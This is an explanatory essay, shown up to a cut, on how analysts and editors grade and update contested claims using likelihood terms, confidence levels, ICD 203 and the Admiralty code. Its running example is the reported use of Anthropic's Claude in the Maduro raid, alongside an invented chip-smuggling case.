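# Grading and updating contested claims about AI in war, chip smuggling and model theft

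## What is contested and what a label can say about it

Many current claims about artificial intelligence concern classified military networks, the trade in export-controlled chips, or the servers where AI developers keep their models, none of which outsiders can inspect. The evidence usually consists of what unnamed people told a reporter, an official accusation, a company's denial or a spokesperson's refusal to comment. Journalists, intelligence analysts and the editors of trackers (regularly updated public databases of events or claims) must still tell readers how much to believe these claims. Many use a status label, a short mark such as "alleged", "likely" or "confirmed" that shows how well established a claim is at a stated date. Practitioners disagree about what these labels should mean, how to assign them and when to change them.

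### The report that Claude took part in the Maduro raid

On 13 February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US military had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the 3 January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The story, reprinted in To Vima (2026), cites "people familiar with the matter", who also said the military had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data company whose tools the Defense Department commonly uses. The department declined to comment, and Palantir did not immediately reply. Anthropic's spokesman said the company could not comment on any specific operation, classified or not, and that any use of Claude must comply with its usage policies.

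Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cites two sources of its own, also unnamed, who said Claude was used during the active operation as well as in the preparations. Axios could not confirm exactly what Claude had done, and it left open whether Palantir was the channel, though the Journal's sources had been definite that it was. A senior administration official then told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, "indicating that they might not approve if it was". The official objected to the question without confirming that Claude was used. Anthropic denied this account. Its spokesperson said the company "has not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations" with the department, nor with Palantir or any other industry partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

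The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, spoke on the record only about the contract. He said that the department was reviewing its relationship with Anthropic, according to *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) in *Fortune*. By then Anthropic had widened its denial, saying it had neither discussed specific operations with industry partners nor "expressed concerns to" them, with the same exception for technical talk.

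### What officials and courts have added since

Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the department's use of Claude, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare. In March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two federal courts. More has come out through the lawsuits than from any spokesperson, but not quite enough to settle the central claim.

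Emil Michael, the under secretary who made the department's case, wrote in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "during a time of active military operations". In a later declaration, Michael explained that he was referring to a remark an Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the incident without naming the operation or the vendor. The court noted that the record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the task or something else. Neither side disputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the end of February that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that situation.

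Both parties therefore argued as though the military had used Claude in some operation. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said on a podcast in early March that the feud began with a question Anthropic asked Palantir after the Venezuela raid. Together with the declaration, this makes it hard to believe that Claude had no part in the raid. That is still an inference, because in the podcast account Anthropic asked *whether* the military had used its model, and the court papers don't name the operation.

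On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld one of the department's designations by two votes to one, and some readers thought this had turned the inference into a finding. The court did not identify the operation, as Martinez (2026) concedes in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro*, but the article also relays a correspondent's post that the ruling had confirmed Claude's involvement. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) traces the opinion's mention of Maduro to media reports that Anthropic had put into the record. Reporters who then cited the judges were repeating earlier press reports. Analysts call this circular reporting, in which several accounts look independent but go back to one origin. Martinez adds that the judges also noted a suggestion by Anthropic that the incident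 concerned an operation to capture a foreign head of state. If so, this suggestion from a litigant is the closest the case has come to naming the raid.

As of early December 2026, no official appears to have confirmed on the record that the military used Claude in the raid, and no official or company has denied it. Neither court made a finding on the point. More may emerge, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November.

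### A claim and the fact that somebody made it

A *claim* is one statement about the world that could be true or false, such as "the US military used Claude in the raid". Whether the Journal's sources made this claim is a separate question, which anyone can answer by reading the newspaper. Reuters kept the two separate on the first day. Its *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) attributed the claim to the Journal and warned that Reuters "could not immediately verify the report". Other writers blurred the distinction and expanded the claim. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), a summary of the same story, says the mission "reportedly included AI-enabled targeting" that helped with the bombing of Caracas. The Wall Street Journal's story mentions the bombing but not targeting.

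The people around a claim also make statements of quite different kinds, which a careless label will confuse.

An *allegation* is an accusation that neither a court nor evidence open to others has established. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's public tracker of company conduct lists the *Guardian*'s story by Christou (2026) under "Allegations", with the title *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction*. The *Guardian*'s own headline ended with "report says". The tracker's label is defensible, but the claim that soldiers used an AI model is not in itself an accusation. It becomes one when read alongside Anthropic's public guidelines, which forbid using Claude to facilitate violence. Even then, the accusation needs care, because the district court recorded that the department's terms were looser than the public ones.

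Anthropic's denial concerned only what the company had discussed and with whom. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for a denial that the military used Claude in the raid.

Someone who says they have seen no evidence for a claim has not denied it. Reuters said it could not verify the Journal's story, which made the story neither more nor less probable. The weight of such a statement depends on what the speaker could have seen. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot directly see how the department uses Claude or read the department's prompts, so Anthropic could honestly have said it had seen no sign of Claude in the raid whether or not Claude was used.

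To *neither confirm nor deny* is to refuse to say whether a claim is true, often under a fixed policy. Anthropic's "We cannot comment" has the form of such a policy, since it covered all operations alike. Palantir's silence on the day of publication was less than a refusal, because the company may simply have missed the reporter's deadline.

Sorting the statements by the claim they bear on shows how little of the public argument touched the report that started it.

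| Claim | Who asserts it | What those concerned have answered |
|---|---|---|
| The military used Claude in the raid | The Journal's sources; the two sources of Axios | The Pentagon declined to comment; Anthropic "cannot comment" |
| Anthropic asked Palantir about that use | The Journal's sources; a senior official, unnamed; Michael, by name | Anthropic at first allowed only for routine technical talk, and later described the inquiry as routine |
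| Anthropic objected to that use | The Pentagon and Palantir, who read the question that way | Anthropic denies having expressed concerns |
| Anthropic discussed a specific operation with the department | Undisputed in court: Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection | Anthropic had denied any such discussion in mid-February |

The spokesperson's denial in the last row may have been true when Axios printed it and out of date a week or so later, even though it now looks false. The court placed Amodei's assurance before 27 February without giving a day. A tracker that recorded the denial without its date would make Anthropic look worse than the evidence warrants.

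### Four things a label can express

An editor who puts a one-word label on the claim that the military used Claude in the raid could be answering any of four questions.

One is *likelihood*, or how probable the claim is, which people give in words ("likely", "almost certain") or as a percentage. On the evidence above, the claim is likely because two news organisations found people who vouched for it, an under secretary tied Anthropic's question to the raid, and nobody has contradicted it.

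A *confidence level* describes how good the basis for that judgment is, and analysts usually give it as high, moderate or low. For the raid it can hardly be high, because no document is public, every direct witness is anonymous, and nobody outside the government and a few companies can tell whether Axios's sources overlap with the Journal's. Probability and confidence need separate scales because one can be high when the other is not. The probability that a fair coin lands heads is only one half, but confidence in that figure is as high as it can be. The claim about the raid has a fairly high probability but rests on thin evidence.

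The editor might instead mean to grade the source, which involves two separate judgments. *Source reliability* is how far someone's record and access justify trust, and *information credibility* is how believable a particular report is, whoever supplied it. The Journal's reporters know who their sources are and can judge both. Readers can judge the newspaper and the plausibility of the story, but must trust the reporters about the sources.

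Finally, the word might mark the stage of a formal process, as "charged", "convicted" and "under appeal" do. Such words are precise and easy to check, but they can badly mislead when the process concerns a different question. The lawsuits between Anthropic and the department are about whether the government may exclude a supplier. A tracker that marked the raid claim "before the courts" would be accurate about the lawsuits but would mislead readers about what the judges had to decide.

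Most of the words editors use don't separate these questions. "Unconfirmed" might mean improbable, thinly sourced, or awaiting an official statement that will never come. "Disputed" is worse in this case, because the parties dispute whether Anthropic objected, but hardly anyone has disputed the use itself.

### Updating with Bayes' rule

Of the four, only likelihood has an arithmetic for updating. It is easiest in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1 and a probability of 80 per cent is odds of 4. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

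odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If C is the claim and E is the evidence, the probability of C given E is P(E given C) × P(C) ÷ P(E), and the probability that C is false given E is P(E given not C) × P(not C) ÷ P(E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E) and gives the rule that the odds of C after seeing E are the odds before seeing it times the likelihood ratio.

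The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst who has read only the Journal's story gives the claim about Claude even odds, or 1. Axios then reports that two people vouch for the story. The analyst estimates that Axios would have found two such people 60 per cent of the time if the story were true and 15 per cent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 15 = 4, which raises the odds from 1 to 4 and the probability from 50 to 80 per cent.

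If Axios's sources had only heard the story from someone who had also briefed the Journal, they would have passed on a false story nearly as often as a true one, say 50 per cent of the time. The ratio would then fall to 1.2, and the probability would reach only about 55 per cent. The appeals court's opinion does not change the probability at all. The judges mentioned the press reports because Anthropic had filed them, and would have done so whether the reports were right or wrong, so the ratio is 1. With circular reporting like this, a reader who multiplies the odds by 4 each time the story reappears will soon be nearly certain of a claim that rests on one conversation. Each new ratio has to allow for the evidence already counted.

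The starting odds need reasons too. At the time of the raid, Claude was the only model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified systems, as Axios reported, and the Pentagon reached it mainly through Palantir. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs", Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026), meaning large language models such as Claude. An analyst who knew both facts would have started above even odds, though neither shows that Claude was used in the Caracas raid.

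Four traditions label claims like this one differently. Intelligence analysts state likelihood and confidence separately, as the American directive ICD 203 requires, so an analyst might write "likely" in one sentence and "low to moderate confidence" in another. Military source grading, known as the Admiralty code, gives the source a letter and the report a number. A grader outside the newsroom would have to leave the Journal's informants unrated. Journalists attribute the claim and withhold a verdict until they have verified it, as Reuters did. Courts, official investigators and incident databases assign a status by fixed rules, and under those rules the status of the claim about the raid would be reported and undecided. The traditions disagree about how much a denial or a refusal to comment should count, whether one label can cover a claim with several parts, how readers understand labels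 and corrections, and when new evidence should change a label.

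## The case for stating likelihood and confidence separately

Intelligence analysts often have to judge claims like the one about Claude and the Maduro raid, where somebody knows the answer but will not give it. American and British analysts now state how likely such a claim is and, separately, how good the basis for that judgment is. Their agencies developed their terms for likelihood first, after finding that ordinary language conveyed it badly.

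### Kent's odds table

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned policymakers in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had taken it to mean far lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording, and their odds ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. Written as ratios, those are 0.25 and 4. Under Bayes' rule, a reader would need two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, to move from the lowest odds to the highest.

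Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a table that ties words to numbers. Their first draft matched eleven phrases to eleven sets of odds, but they dropped it because intelligence data could not justify such fine distinctions. The final version has five bands: "almost certain" (93 per cent, give or take 6), "probable" (75, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50, give or take 10), "probably not" (30, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7, give or take 5). Kent reminded readers that analysts who call an event unlikely are still giving it about one chance in four.

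Kent also held that "reportedly" on its own has no evaluative weight, because analysts handle scores of reports a day, ranging from almost certain truth to almost certain nonsense. By that standard, the Small Wars Journal summary, which said the raid "reportedly included AI-enabled targeting", gave readers no help in deciding whether to believe the claim. Stacked hedges multiply if a reader takes them literally. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 per cent, "we believe it is likely" comes to about 56 per cent, though the writer almost always means just "likely". Kent wanted writers to use "possible" only for important matters whose odds nobody can estimate, and without modifiers such as "distinctly" or "serious".

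Several colleagues resisted Kent's table of odds. Kent called them "poets" and the table's supporters, Kent included, "mathematicians". The poets thought that such a table gives language a bogus precision, and that a writer on such speculative matters can convey only a general sense. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss a word's exact meaning however carefully the writer chose it. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions. Psychologists have since run experiments on the same problem. The poets' point is a stronger argument against unexplained words than against the table, because an editor using Kent's scheme can easily print the percentage next to the word, which the poets' style doesn't allow.

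### The 1976 trial

Kent's table covered only likelihood. In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, tried adding a second scale. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the trial to senior Pentagon officials who had tired of phrases such as "it is believed". In selected reports, analysts gave a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid and a letter for their confidence in the source material (A for high, B for medium, C for low).

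Afterwards the agency surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most favoured the percentages, but there was "little enthusiasm" for the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began putting percentages on every major judgment in one of its main series of reports.

That result is weak evidence against using two scales, since only about one reader in six replied and the agency asked what they found useful, not what they had understood. The letters were also a poor version of the idea, because they graded only the sources and a "B" beside "70%" gives no reason for the doubt.

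The percentages stayed in use until at least August 1977, and probably for about two years after that. Marchio attributes their end largely to the departure of the officials who had pushed for them. Some analysts had also feared that a figure would make a hunch seem more precise than it was. Don Mathis, who wrote reports for the agency in those years, recalled that it had not consistently tracked whether its judgments proved accurate. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether events an analyst rated 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time.

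### What ICD 203 requires

Confidence levels returned in the early 2000s without a definition, including in the October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, which turned out to be badly wrong. In 2004 Congress ordered regular checks on whether American intelligence agencies' reports properly expressed uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. Senior readers kept complaining, particularly about sentences that contained both a likelihood and a confidence level. In 2013 a deputy director, Robert Cardillo, told writers of the most senior reports to put the two in separate statements, and the rule became part of the directive in 2015.

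ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts who state a likelihood to use one of two sets of seven terms, in which each term is tied to a range of percentages. Analysts should not mix the sets without a note explaining that corresponding terms mean the same thing. An analyst who also gives a confidence level "must not combine" it with a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

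Analysts should also, "as appropriate", name indicators that would change their judgment if detected. They should explain, without boilerplate, how a major judgment agrees with or departs from what the agency published before, and what new information or reasoning led to it. Daily reports and other recurring products need only note changes. That is a sensible model for a tracker, which would otherwise fill up with entries reporting no change.

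The directive has hardly changed since. One technical amendment, in late 2022, concerned the office that hears analysts' complaints about bias, and another required annual training in the standards. Neither changed the rules on uncertainty. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes ICD 203, and no substantive revision appears to have come out by early December 2026.

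The best reason for using two scales is that a probability calculated with Bayes' rule doesn't show how well the person who supplied the likelihood ratio knew it. A rumour and a coin toss can both have a probability of 50 per cent, but a single telephone call might settle the rumour. A reader who must act today needs the likelihood, while one who could wait or pay for an investigation also needs to know how easily it might change.

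Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences helps prevent a misreading. "Moderate confidence that the chips were smuggled" sounds like a probability of about 60 per cent, when the analyst may have meant 90 per cent, based on sources of middling quality. Readers are unlikely to make that mistake when the likelihood is stated on its own as a percentage.

Clear likelihoods also make it possible to check how often judgments turn out to be right. CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020) describes a conference where an Australian official explained that the country's Office of National Intelligence reviews its key judgments after a year to see whether they are still valid. Branches must defend their assessments to a senior manager. The review takes analysts away from new work, and some have come to think that the key judgments are all that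 matters in a report. Few news organisations or trackers do anything comparable, but the experts at the conference agreed that the concepts behind ICD 203 also apply outside government.

### The British yardstick

British analysts use a similar scale, which Defence Intelligence developed in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the current version. Analysts state likelihoods in words rather than figures to avoid implying too much precision, and the scale gives the approximate percentages for each word.

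| ICD 203 term (permitted synonym) | Per cent | UK yardstick term | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance (remote) | 1–5 | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5 |
| Very unlikely (highly improbable) | 5–20 | Highly unlikely | about 10–20 |
| Unlikely (improbable) | 20–45 | Unlikely | about 25–35 |
| Roughly even chance (roughly even odds) | 45–55 | Realistic possibility | about 40 to just under 50 |
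| Likely (probable) | 55–80 | Likely or probable | about 55–75 |
| Very likely (highly probable) | 80–95 | Highly likely | about 80–90 |
| Almost certain (nearly certain) | 95–99 | Almost certain | about 95 to just under 100 |

Adjacent American bands share an endpoint, so 80 per cent is both "likely" and "very likely". The British scale has gaps between its bands, so it has no term for 78 per cent or for exactly 50 per cent. An analyst whose estimate is 78 per cent must decide whether the evidence supports 75 or 80, which may be a useful discipline.

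Kent wanted to abolish phrases like "realistic possibility", in which an adjective modifies "possibility", though the British scale does at least give this one a number. At 42 per cent, a British analyst would write "realistic possibility" and an American "unlikely". A tracker that copied both terms would appear to record a disagreement, even though the two estimates were the same. An editor who quotes official likelihoods should say which scale they come from.

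### Criticism from inside the agencies

A paper by researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, makes the most damaging case against the confidence scale. It covers information up to April 2019, and ODNI released it in June 2024 under the freedom of information law. The researchers accept that analysts should express uncertainty, but they object that ICD 203 never defined confidence levels, so each agency defined them itself. Most agreed on high, moderate and low, but not on how to choose among them. All the agencies looked mainly at the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the chance of deception by an adversary.

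Some definitions existed outside the directive. The National Intelligence Council had long printed an explanatory box in the joint estimates it produces. In that box, which Marchio reproduces, "moderate" means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for a higher rating. According to the university's researchers, neither the box nor the agencies' many guidance notes ended the disagreement. One analyst complained in an internal forum that colleagues were trying to use one scale to express ideas that need at least two.

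The researchers also argue that the two scales are "separate but not separable", and illustrate this with two forecasts about the imaginary countries of Sylvania and Freedonia. In the first, analysts judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia tomorrow. In the second, they judge with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will. The researchers call the first plausible and the second nonsensical. On the ICD 203 scale, "almost certainly" leaves at most a 5 per cent chance of error. Analysts need strong evidence to make such a firm judgment, and by reporting low confidence they admit that they lack it.

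Whether the second forecast is nonsense depends on the missing definition of confidence. Suppose a habitual liar reports that it snowed in Moscow last January. Given Moscow's climate, the claim is almost certainly true. An agency that defines confidence as trust in the source could reasonably write "almost certain" and "low confidence". An agency that defines it as the soundness of the whole basis for the judgment would also count the climate and write "high confidence". Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact and still publish opposite confidence ratings. A public tracker that used "high, moderate, low" without defining confidence would have the same problem.

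The researchers also mention that most products seem to default to "moderate". They give no count, so this is an insiders' impression, but it is believable because the middle rating is the easiest to defend to a supervisor. If nearly every judgment receives the same rating, the rating cannot help readers tell strong judgments from weak ones.

They then set out four options. The agencies could *reinforce* confidence levels by keeping the idea and writing one clear definition for everyone, which they should first test in a trial that is allowed to fail. They could *refine* them by rebuilding the concept. Analysts borrowed the word "confidence" from statistics but not the formulas that link data to a margin of error, so refining would mean spelling out how an analyst gets from information to a rating without them. The agencies could also *replace* confidence levels with some other way of conveying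 uncertainty, or *do nothing*. The researchers asked their readers to vote, but they hint at doubts about the first option when they remark that it assumes the theory is sound, and that the problem seems to lie in the theory.

The British guidance of 2025 comes close to the first option. Analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low under three headings: the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They must also explain in writing where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, what would raise the confidence. This answers much of the American criticism, although the UK government does not publish the rule for combining the three headings into one rating. The volatility heading suits forecasts better than contested past events. The answer to whether the military used Claude in a raid last January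 can't change, even if the evidence changes quickly. For such claims, the written explanation is more useful than the rating.

American officials told the 2020 conference that analysts might treat the standards as boxes to tick, and a later opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, warns of a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". Written standards also can't settle who decides whether an analyst has met them. On 20 February 2026 the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 of the agency's reports for failing the tradecraft standards and for lack of political independence (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out, and an internal review agreed. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, objected that political appointees had made a judgment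 that belongs to intelligence professionals (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). ICD 203's standard of objectivity is far more open to this kind of dispute than its rules on likelihood, because anyone can check whether a report used one of the seven likelihood terms.

### Rewriting a vague sentence about smuggled chips

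An invented but typical sentence reads, "A Chinese AI developer is reportedly believed to have obtained thousands of banned Nvidia chips through a Malaysian reseller." If import records show the reseller bringing restricted chips into Malaysia this year, and a newspaper has quoted two unnamed people who say the chips went on to the developer, an analyst could put the sentence into ICD 203 form as follows.

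1. *Separate the information from the judgment.* The imports are on record. The onward shipment is what two people told a reporter. That the two are right is the analyst's own conclusion, if the analyst reaches it.

2. *State one claim that could turn out false.* "Thousands" and "obtained" are too loose. The analyst settles on this: the developer has received at least 1,000 of the chips that the reseller imported this year.

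3. *Estimate the likelihood.* Before the newspaper's story, the analyst thought that about one such shipment in three reaches China, which makes the odds 0.5. If the claim is true, the newspaper would have found two such people 60 per cent of the time. If it is false, the figure depends on how the two learned of the shipment. It is 15 per cent if each learned of it separately and 50 per cent if one merely heard it from the other. The analyst cannot tell which happened, thinks both equally probable, and so uses the average of 32.5 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 32.5, or about 1.85. The odds rise from 0.5 to about 0.92, a probability of 48 per cent, and the ICD 203 term is "roughly even chance".

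4. *Rate the confidence, with the reason.* If the two people turn out to have learned of the shipment separately, the ratio becomes 4 and the probability 67 per cent, or "likely". If one was repeating the other, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the probability to about 38 per cent, or "unlikely". One unknown fact can move the judgment by a whole band in either direction, so confidence is low.

5. *Add an alternative, the indicators and the change.* The reseller might have kept the chips in Malaysia and rented them to the developer over the internet. The analyst also says what would raise or lower the estimate, and how it differs from the last one.

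The entry then reads:

> As of 5 December 2026, there is a roughly even chance (45–55 per cent) that the developer has received at least 1,000 of the restricted chips that the reseller imported this year. Confidence in this judgment is low because it depends on two unnamed people, one of whom may have heard the story from the other. Import records show the chips entering Malaysia, and no public record shows them leaving. The reseller may have kept the chips and rented them to the developer remotely. An inspection that found them in Malaysia would lower the estimate, and serial numbers from a data centre in China would raise it. In October, before the newspaper's story, this entry read "unlikely".

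The confidence sentence gives readers the reason for the doubt about the two sources and shows a reporter which question to ask next. A strict Bayesian might call it redundant, since that doubt has already lowered the likelihood from 67 to 48 per cent. But readers can't see the doubt in the number, and without the sentence the entry would look the same as one for a coin toss.

The new version is several times as long as the old one, but it still omits who first made the accusation and how the developer answered it. It also does not grade the newspaper separately from this story, as military graders would with the Admiralty code. The "one in three" and the other figures in step 3 are the analyst's guesses. An honest tracker would publish them too, because a sceptic who thinks that one shipment in ten reaches China would arrive at "very unlikely" from the same evidence. None of the seven terms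 means that nobody can put odds on the claim. Kent kept "possible" for that case, and the National Intelligence Council's box used "might". Without such a word, an analyst who has no idea may write "roughly even chance", which readers will take for an estimate.

ODNI wrote the standards for officials who can question the analyst and ask to see the sources. A tracker's readers can do neither, so its editors have to explain more of their reasoning. ICD 203 also exempts purely law enforcement information, which would include much of the evidence in a criminal smuggling case.

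## The case for grading the source and the report separately

Analysts assign an ICD 203 likelihood to a claim after weighing everything known about it. Military intelligence staff grade each report as it arrives. NATO forces do this with the Admiralty code, which gives the source a letter and the report a number. "B2" means a usually reliable source supplied a report that is probably true.

### The letters and the numbers

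The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed the code during the Second World War. Ewen Montagu, who served there, credited the division's director, John Godfrey, with it. According to the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, the Admiralty often received reports about the same thing weeks or months apart and needed uniform grades to compare them.

The definitions below, slightly shortened, come from a NATO standard of January 2003 that Dragos reproduces in *STANAG 2511*.

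| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources: certainly has a different origin from what is already known |
| B | Usually reliable: right in the past, some doubt in this case | 2 | Probably true: may not be independent, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, worth some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: little confirmation, but fits the subject's known behaviour |
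| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: used before and not worth any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged: not used before | 6 | Truth cannot be judged: new, with nothing to compare it with |

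F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for a judgment. They are not the worst grades, although a reader used to American school marks may well take an F for a fail.

The wording of the credibility grades varies. In NATO's *AJP-2.1*, a later manual on intelligence procedures, 1 means "completely credible", so a grader who finds a single report wholly convincing can give it a 1 without a second source. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) sets out a version in which a possible report on a subject with no other information gets a 4. Under NATO's 2003 wording, the same report gets a 6. Given the same facts, one grader could therefore rate a tip about an unknown chip reseller "doubtful" while another rates it impossible to judge.

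The grade belongs to the report and not to the claim. NATO staff combine the graded reports later, and only then give their conclusion a confidence level and a probability. (NATO's "likely" runs from 60 to 90 per cent, a third scale to keep apart from the American and British ones.)

### Why one grade is not enough

A source's track record doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. Suppose a customs officer whose tips have always checked out repeats a rumour that a reseller sent 10,000 banned chips to China, far more than the reseller ever imported. The officer gets an A for reliability and the tip gets a 5 for credibility. Then a smuggler who has repeatedly lied to investigators names a warehouse and a date, and an independent shipping record matches both. The smuggler gets an E and the tip gets a 1. An investigator who gave each tip a single overall mark might rate both as middling.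 With separate grades, the investigator can see that the rumour needs an explanation and that the warehouse is worth visiting.

The OSINTion warns in *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source* that many investigators who work from public material judge the source and the report together without noticing. It adds that reliability goes out of date, because organisations change their leadership, people acquire agendas and websites change hands. A reliability letter therefore needs a date, just as a status label does.

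NATO tells graders to judge the source and the report independently so that neither grade influences the other. If a trusted source's mistake gets a 1 merely because the source is an A, the next reader will think that another source has confirmed it.

Bayes' rule is another reason to grade the source and the report separately. A source who is usually right will report true things far more often than false ones, so the source's letter grade helps estimate the likelihood ratio. How well the report fits what was already known helps estimate the prior odds. An analyst who grades them separately can multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio without counting the same evidence twice.

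The numbers 1 and 2 in the 2003 standard also depend on what other sources have reported, so they don't grade only the report itself. A 1 depends more on whether the sources are independent than on how good they are. Two independent rumours, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, together raise even odds to 1.44 to 1, a probability of 59 per cent, yet the second rumour qualifies as "confirmed by other sources".

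### Grading the Journal and Axios

On 13 February 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US military used Claude in the raid that captured Maduro. To grade this claim, a grader first has to decide who the source is. The newspaper has a long record and might fairly get a B, since some doubt remains in any particular case. But its reporters did not see the raid. The claim comes from their informants, and an outside grader would have to give those informants an F, because nobody outside the newsroom knows whether they have been right before.

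On that day, readers could not be sure that any confirmation of the story was independent, but the story fitted what people already knew about Claude's place on the military's classified systems and about Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Its number is therefore 3, "possibly true". The informants' report gets a full grade of F3, and the newspaper that carried it gets a B.

Axios published its own story the same day. The outlet again gets a B, and its two unnamed sources again get an F. Axios added that the military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite imagery and intelligence, according to a copy of the story on the aggregator Briefly, *Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude during Maduro raid*. This background supports the number, which grades the report, but not the letter, which grades the source.

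Under the 2003 wording, the second story could raise the grade from 3 to 1 only if the grader were certain that its information had a different origin, and nobody outside the two newsrooms can tell whether the informants overlap. A 2 doesn't require that certainty, but it does require enough good earlier reports to establish that the information is likely true. On 13 February there was only one earlier report, so a strict grader would have left both stories at 3 that evening.

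A grade of 2 is easier to defend now that Emil Michael, the under secretary, has tied Anthropic's question to the Venezuela raid. He is a named source who had access. But he also had a stake in a dispute with Anthropic and did not say outright that the military used Claude in the raid, so the claim still falls short of a 1.

### Circular reporting

Other publications soon carried the story. Reuters attributed it to the Journal, as did Fox News in *US troops blasted through steel doors 'like it was like papier-mache'* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) relied on Axios for the detail about the active operation. Channel 8's *U.S. Used Anthropic's Claude AI Model in Raid That Captured Nicolás Maduro* said that "multiple news outlets" had reported the claim, which was true but did not mean that there were multiple informants. Small Wars Journal left the attribution out of its headline.

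None of this repetition should change the grade, because it adds nobody to the informants who spoke to the Journal and Axios.

A single newsroom can also report a claim with more certainty over time. On 13 February Axios attributed the claim that Claude was used in the Maduro raid to two sources. Three days later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) stated it as fact, "as Axios reported on Friday". On 24 February a photo caption in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) referred to "the Maduro raid, in which Claude was used", without attribution. The reporters may have become more confident in those eleven days, but readers can't tell from the caption.

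Military staff have a procedure to prevent circular reporting. NATO defines this as units using other units' intelligence to support their own reports before all-source analysts have combined the material. If a unit that intercepts radio traffic cites an informant's report to strengthen its own, headquarters receives two reports and may count the informant twice. NATO therefore wants collectors to report only their own material and leave the combining to the analysts, which also leaves an audit trail. Newspapers can't work this way because covering each other's scoops is part of the job, but the editor of a tracker can at least record where each report's information came from. Most of the raid stories would then be listed under the same two sources.

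The appeals court's ruling, which some readers took as confirmation of the raid claim, shows why such a record is needed. Martinez reported the ruling under a headline saying that AI had played a "key role", although according to the article the technology's function remains undisclosed. The judges' mention of Maduro goes back to the same informants, who are still graded F. A careless grader would miss this and write A1, with the A for a federal court and the 1 for the agreement between the court and the press. According to Martinez, the court itself described an Anthropic executive raising concerns about a contractor's use of Claude in a "sensitive overseas military operation". That account deserves a high letter, but it is a broader claim that doesn't name Venezuela.

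### Do graders keep the two scales apart?

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) examined 695 grades that American army intelligence officers gave during field exercises. Icard recounts that 608 of them, or 87 per cent, paired a letter with the number of the same rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on to F6). B2 alone accounted for 518, about three in four. The officers never used 21 of the 36 possible grades.

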